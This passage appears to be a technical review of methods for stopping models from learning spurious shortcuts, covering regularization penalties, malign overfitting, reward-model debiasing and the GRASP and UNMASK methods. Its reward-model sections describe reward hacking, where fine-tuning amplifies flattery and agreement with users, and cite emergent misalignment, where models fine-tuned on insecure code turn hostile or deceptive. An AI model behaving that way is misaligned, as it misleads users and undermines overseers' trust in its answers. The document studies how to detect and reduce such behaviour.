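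One of their simulations shows how L1 can favour a shortcut. The label contains U₁ + 2U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are unknown causes, and the shortcut S equals the same sum plus a known concept. The model can fit the training data with either U₁ and U₂ or S, so the penalty determines which it uses. The L1 penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 for U₁ and U₂ but only 2.3 for S after scaling to unit variance, so L1 puts the weight on S. The L2 penalty is lowest when the model relies about equally on S and the real causes.

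Hong and colleagues prove that L1 and EYE can increase a shortcut's weight, and they claim that L2 and the two causal penalties never do. But their proof for L2 shows only that certain combinations of weights shrink, and an individual weight can still grow. Suppose the label equals a core feature U, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with U. Both features have unit variance. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on U and 0 on the shortcut. Adding half the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error changes them to 0.53 and 0.25, so the model relies less on the core feature and starts using the shortcut.

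Their experiments agree with this calculation. The table gives mean squared error on test data where the shortcut is no longer informative, for three levels of correlation in training between the shortcut and an unknown cause.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
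| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 and EYE helped when the shortcut was nearly unrelated to the unknown cause but did serious harm when their correlation was 0.41. All the penalties worked when the shortcut overlapped only with known concepts, because the model could shift its weight to those concepts. They did not work as well in a neural network with the penalty on its first layer.

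The causal-effect penalty looks perfect because Hong and colleagues set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1 by hand. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut also reduced predictive performance, and all except the causal-effect penalty pushed the weights on unknown causes toward zero.

A conditional penalty behaves differently in the example with U. Once the label is fixed, U is fixed too, so any remaining variation in the output comes from the shortcut. The penalty is zero for a model that uses only U and positive for one that also uses the shortcut. Features that share information are still a problem. A weight penalty cannot separate them, and a penalty on the representation can remove one along with the other, as happened with lipstick.

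### Scaling the penalty by an estimated effect

Kumar and colleagues try to estimate the effects that Hong and colleagues supplied by hand. Their method requires several recorded attributes but does not require anyone to say which are spurious. It has two stages:

1. Estimate each attribute's causal effect t on the label, meaning the average change in the label if someone changed the attribute and left everything else alone.
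2. Train the classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between t and the change in its prediction when the attribute changes in the input.

If t is zero, the penalty pushes the model to ignore the attribute. If t is 0.3, it pushes the model to respond by that amount, so attributes need not be strictly spurious or useful. For a linear model, Kumar and colleagues analyse a simpler version that divides each weight's penalty by |t|, the form that Hong and colleagues tested. With one causal and one spurious feature, Kumar and colleagues prove that this version selects the right classifier as long as the causal feature has the larger estimated effect. The proof assumes that the representation already separates the features.

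A developer can determine the attribute's effect from the data if the label depends only on the visible input, as when annotators rate a text, and the developer knows how changing the attribute changes that input. Hidden common causes can make the estimate badly wrong. In a simulated text task, a spurious attribute with no effect had an estimated effect of about 0.7 when it agreed with a hidden cause of the label 99% of the time. The real cause had an effect of 0.29. The estimates already ranked the spurious attribute above the real cause at 80% agreement, yet Kumar and colleagues still found better average group accuracy than with any baseline. The full penalty may help because it still limits how strongly the model responds to the attribute, even when that limit is too loose.

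They give no guarantee for anti-causal data, and the running example shows why. Changing a bird's shape in a photograph does not change its species, so the true effect of even the core feature is zero. An estimator that compares labels while holding the other feature fixed would estimate an effect of 0.67 for the core feature Z and 0.28 for the shortcut C, so the linear penalty would be more than twice as strong on the core feature.

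### When a model fits its training data perfectly

Even a penalty on the right attribute can stop working in a large network. A penalty on losses, like the conditional penalty on final predictions discussed earlier, vanishes once the network fits every training label with near certainty. The loss is then close to zero in every group and environment, so differences in loss and the IRMv1 penalty are also close to zero, regardless of how the network treats new images.

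Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a stronger result for linear classifiers. Their data come from two environments. In each, the average input for label y, coded −1 or 1, is

y(μ_c + θμ_s),

where μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is the spurious direction and θ is the strength of the spurious association. The rest of the input is random noise. The theorem constructs cases with more dimensions than training examples in which three things hold with high probability:

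- A classifier can separate all the training examples by their labels.
- A method that does not insist on perfect separation can learn a classifier with low error for every θ between −1 and 1.
- Every method that separates the training examples with some minimum margin, however small that minimum, learns a classifier that is wrong at least half the time for some θ in this range.

This happens because a classifier memorises by adding up weighted copies of its training examples, which separates them because in many dimensions each example's noise points in almost its own direction. Each copy from an environment with θ = 1 adds some of μ_s. Suppose there are 800 such examples and 100 with θ = 0, all weighted equally, and that μ_c has length 1 and μ_s has length 2. The spurious part of the classifier's signal is then 800 × 4 = 3,200 and the core part is 900 × 1 = 900. If the association reverses,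 the spurious part outweighs the core part and the classifier does worse than chance. To cancel the spurious part, the classifier would need zero or negative weights on many of the 800 examples, and it would then no longer fit them.

A classifier that relies on μ_c alone can also separate the training data in these cases. But the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that separate them equally well, so no penalty computed on those data can reliably select it.

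Wald and colleagues checked this in simulations with 800 and 100 examples. IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and group DRO all improved on ERM when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, every method fitted the training data perfectly and its accuracy under shift approached ERM's. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random features of a pretrained network and penalized the difference in false negative rate between backgrounds. The penalty stopped reducing that difference at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the training set perfectly.

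To fix this, they apply the penalty where the model cannot memorise. They first train a separate classifier in each environment, then learn only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, that combine the classifiers under an invariance constraint. Suppose θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Apart from noise, the classifiers are μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + 0.5μ_s. With v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1, the spurious parts cancel and 0.5μ_c remains. In theory, the second step uses held-out data, but on Waterbirds they reused the training set. Adding the penalty there reduced the difference between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of how many features the classifiers had.

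## Do these methods carry over to language models and reward models?

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers with a fixed set of labels. A language model writes open-ended answers instead, and developers often train it with a reward model, a network that scores each answer to a prompt. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score by minimising

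−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and r is the score. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with the user, so a reward model can learn length and agreement as shortcuts.

### How fine-tuning amplifies a shortcut

Developers then fine-tune the language model to maximise its average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting version. In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its starting probability times a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

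Suppose a flattering opening adds 0.5 to an answer's score. The reward model then predicts that people prefer the flattering version of the same answer 62% of the time, which is a weak preference. But if β is 0.1 and the language model flattered users in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning, it will flatter them in 94% after ideal fine-tuning. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Fine-tuning also changes the answers the reward model scores. The guarantee for conditional invariance assumes that inputs within each group stay the same, so it doesn't cover the new answers.

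### An MMD penalty on the reward model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. They divide the answers into M bins by the spurious attribute, such as length, and add a penalty to the loss above:

λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m(r), P_{m′}(r)).

P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum covers every pair of bins. The marginal version compares these distributions over all answers, while the conditional version compares them separately for preferred and rejected answers. Splitting a batch of 128 answer pairs into up to 30 length bins leaves about four preferred answers per bin, so the conditional estimate is noisy.

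Both versions need a recorded attribute. Wang and colleagues tested four biases with the language model Llama-3 8B. A program can record length or the presence of a fixed phrase, but the other experiments used existing concept annotations and lists of demographic keywords.

**Agreement with the user.** In this partly artificial dataset, the user suggests an answer to a question. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. After fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers per prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The conditional penalty suits these data because the label determined where the phrase went.

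This measure can exaggerate the improvement. If the model used the phrase at the same rate for every prompt, a result of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of its answers still contained it. The user's suggestion was correct in these prompts, so the experiment tests whether the model uses a phrase rather than whether it agrees with false claims.

**Length.** The researchers compared 60 models trained with the penalty against 56 trained with an ordinary reward model, most of them with an explicit deduction for length. The penalised models generally had better win rates against the starting model. Stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This could be an overcorrection, because if scores were independent of length, average length would be the same at every rank.

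**Concepts.** The researchers filtered the data so that every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food, and the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the percent accuracy on reviews that mention a concept, then the size of the remaining bias, where zero is best. Both are averages over three concepts.

| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
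| Ordinary | 70.1 / 13.9 | 73.9 / 18.2 | 67.0 / 9.9 |
| Marginal penalty | 97.7 / 3.8 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 65.3 / 2.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6 / 0.6 | 57.6 / 6.2 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty left less bias for eight of the nine concepts. One reason may be that the marginal penalty cannot detect when a reward model relies only on the concept in this setup. A model that chose "positive" whenever a review mentioned food would give one high and one low score to every pair of answers, so its scores would have the same distribution with and without food. The conditional penalty would detect this shortcut because correct answers to negative reviews that mention food would get low scores. On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy to 57.6%, and a model that ignores the review would also have little bias.

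To study demographic discrimination, the researchers used 35,567 conversations containing demographic words and 60 bins for combinations of age, gender and race. The average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. But the conditional penalty did worse than the ordinary model on gender when names only hinted at it (0.264 compared with 0.181). So neither penalty is best for every bias.

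### Rival methods for reward models

There is little independent evidence on this penalty. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparison in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* because its code was not public. They also argue that it forces preferred and rejected answers to have similar scores. The objective compares bins of the attribute instead, but a marginal penalty can still push the scores of preferred and rejected answers together when better answers really are longer.

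DIR trains a second network to predict a bias attribute of the answer pair, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of both answers. It then penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. DIR still needs the attribute to be recorded, and because the penalty does not condition on the preference, it enforces a form of marginal invariance.

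Other methods are designed to work without naming the shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which splits the representation into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part. An adversary removes information about human preferences from the non-causal part, and another loss term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation.

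The paper reports less sensitivity to length and flattery, but this result does not follow from its objective. Length predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term then favors storing it in the causal part, where it can affect the score. The impossibility theorem for pooled data implies that any success must depend on something beyond this separation, such as which features are easiest for the network to compress.

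*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that gets outside information from a language model, which lists the qualities that make an answer good. Crome then creates pairs of answers that differ in one of these qualities, such as factual accuracy, and pairs labelled as ties that differ mainly in other ways. The method depends on the list of qualities being right, but doesn't require anyone to list the shortcuts.

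*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards answers from which a model can reconstruct the prompt's intention. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 3.6%. An answer that merely restated the question might also earn a high reward this way.

### Reading a spurious direction from the change in weights

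Fine-tuning without a reward model can also teach a language model a shortcut. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code can become hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a malicious persona shared by all the training examples. When earlier researchers presented the same insecure code as educational, the misalignment did not appear.

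An invariance penalty could not help here because every example has the same persona. Their method, GRASP, instead looks at how fine-tuning changes the model:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small change ΔW to it.
2. Decompose each ΔW into parts that each read one direction of the layer's input and write one direction of its output. Keep the strongest part, with output direction u and input direction v.
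3. Discard this fine-tuned model and start again, subtracting ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ from each gradient g, so that the new model learns almost nothing along that direction.

This leaves in place any knowledge that the original model stored along the direction. The method needs no attribute labels but relies on three assumptions. The spurious attribute must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be complex, so that its effect on the weights is spread over many directions. And the attribute's push must be much stronger than the task's, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect when the original model would assign a low probability to the combination of task and attribute. The method therefore uses information from the original model that the fine-tuning data lack.

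Let R be the strength of the task's average push relative to the attribute's, and let d be the number of directions over which the task is spread. If u_S and v_S are the true spurious directions, then

|uᵀu_S| × |vᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2R/√d − (an error that shrinks with more data).

The left side is 1 for a perfect match. With unlimited data, the bound is 0.8 when R = 0.5 and d = 25, but −1 when R = 2 and d = 4. The second bound is vacuous because the left side cannot be negative.

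Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the vacuous case as a feature because the theorem then does not imply that the algorithm has found a shortcut. But the algorithm still blocks the strongest direction it finds, even if that direction belongs to the task. They recommend checking whether the first direction is much stronger than the second, and then inspecting the first. A narrow task could also produce one dominant direction, so the strength check does not show that the direction is spurious.

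The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRASP. The first two rows give the percentage of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned. The last row gives the probability of a right-leaning answer on political topics.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour | Performance on the fine-tuning task |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% → 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
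| Financial posts, 70% right-leaning | 0.473 → 0.397 | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

On insecure code, GRASP did better than a version that used labelled answers to find the direction. That version's misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. These results are strong, but the misalignment test uses only eight questions, repeated 100 times each, and the results don't include the spread between runs. In the medical experiment, another method used GRASP's direction to edit the model's internal activity during training. It followed the task better (2.85) but left more misalignment (1.3%).

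The financial result looks weaker when compared with the original model. The original model gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 0.336, so GRASP removed just over half of the drift. The original model also scored 1.69 for financial content, well above both fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had made the model worse at the task.

### UNMASK: shortcuts as readable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe shortcuts in text classifiers as short programs that anyone can read, such as "more than half of the words appear in both sentences". Their pipeline has four stages:

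1. A language model reads examples without labels and proposes rules. Another language model checks that each program matches its description.
2. A statistical test keeps rules that are associated with a label and repeats the test on separate data. On MNLI (the MultiNLI dataset), this and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 proposals to ten.
3. A language model edits examples so that a rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably, the classifier depends on the rule.
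4. Each verified rule divides the examples into groups by label and by whether the rule applies. Debiasing methods can use these as group labels.

The third stage confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained model. Removing the overlap between sentences lowered the predicted probability of "follows from" by about 13 points. Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise that the rule most strongly associated with a label failed the test on both models. But that rule's average effect was 7.4 points, larger than the effects of two rules that passed for BERT. It applies to only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm it.

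The next table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS, the sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, and its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, both in percent. A product of experts trains the main model alongside a simple one that uses only the shortcuts, so that learning them does less to reduce the main model's training loss.

| Method | HANS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.4 | 59.0 |
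| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| DFR | No better than ERM | 71.8 |

The ranking reverses between the tasks. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that DFR cannot correct sentence patterns spread across three classes because it retrains only the last layer. On CivilComments, DFR's mined groups partly match the identities used in the evaluation. They also balance toxic and non-toxic comments, which alone helps on this dataset. SCER's choice of groups also helps explain its result on HANS, since the groups were based on negation words and HANS tests word overlap.

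On CivilComments, DFR with mined groups did about as well as a published result with hand-labelled groups (70.1%). But the best rules also depended on the method. With a product of experts, groups based on ten one-word insults gave 69.3%, and UNMASK's rules gave 66.0%.

### What a person must still judge

| Method | Needs a recorded attribute | Remaining judgement |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty, DIR | Yes | Which attributes should not affect the score |
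| CausalRM | No | Whether the causal part still contains a shortcut |
| Crome | No | Whether the list of good qualities is right |
| GRASP | No | Whether the blocked direction belongs to the task |
| UNMASK | No | Whether a verified rule is a shortcut or part of the task |

UNMASK's results show how hard it can be to judge whether a feature is spurious. On film reviews, none of the sentiment words it tested passed verification, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that such words are what the task measures. But on CivilComments, the rule with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model that ignored them would be worse at the task.

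The same problem arises with reward models. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two stages to RewardBench2, a newer set of human preferences, and found that apologetic refusals were almost perfectly associated with one outcome in the safety questions. The data alone don't show whether this is a shortcut, because refusing a dangerous request may be the right answer.

Length poses a different problem. In Wang and colleagues' causal diagram, it can influence human preferences directly. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, length will keep predicting their choices in new data, so developers could not identify it as spurious by comparing environments. In that case, a developer who wants the reward model to ignore length is deciding which human preferences should count.
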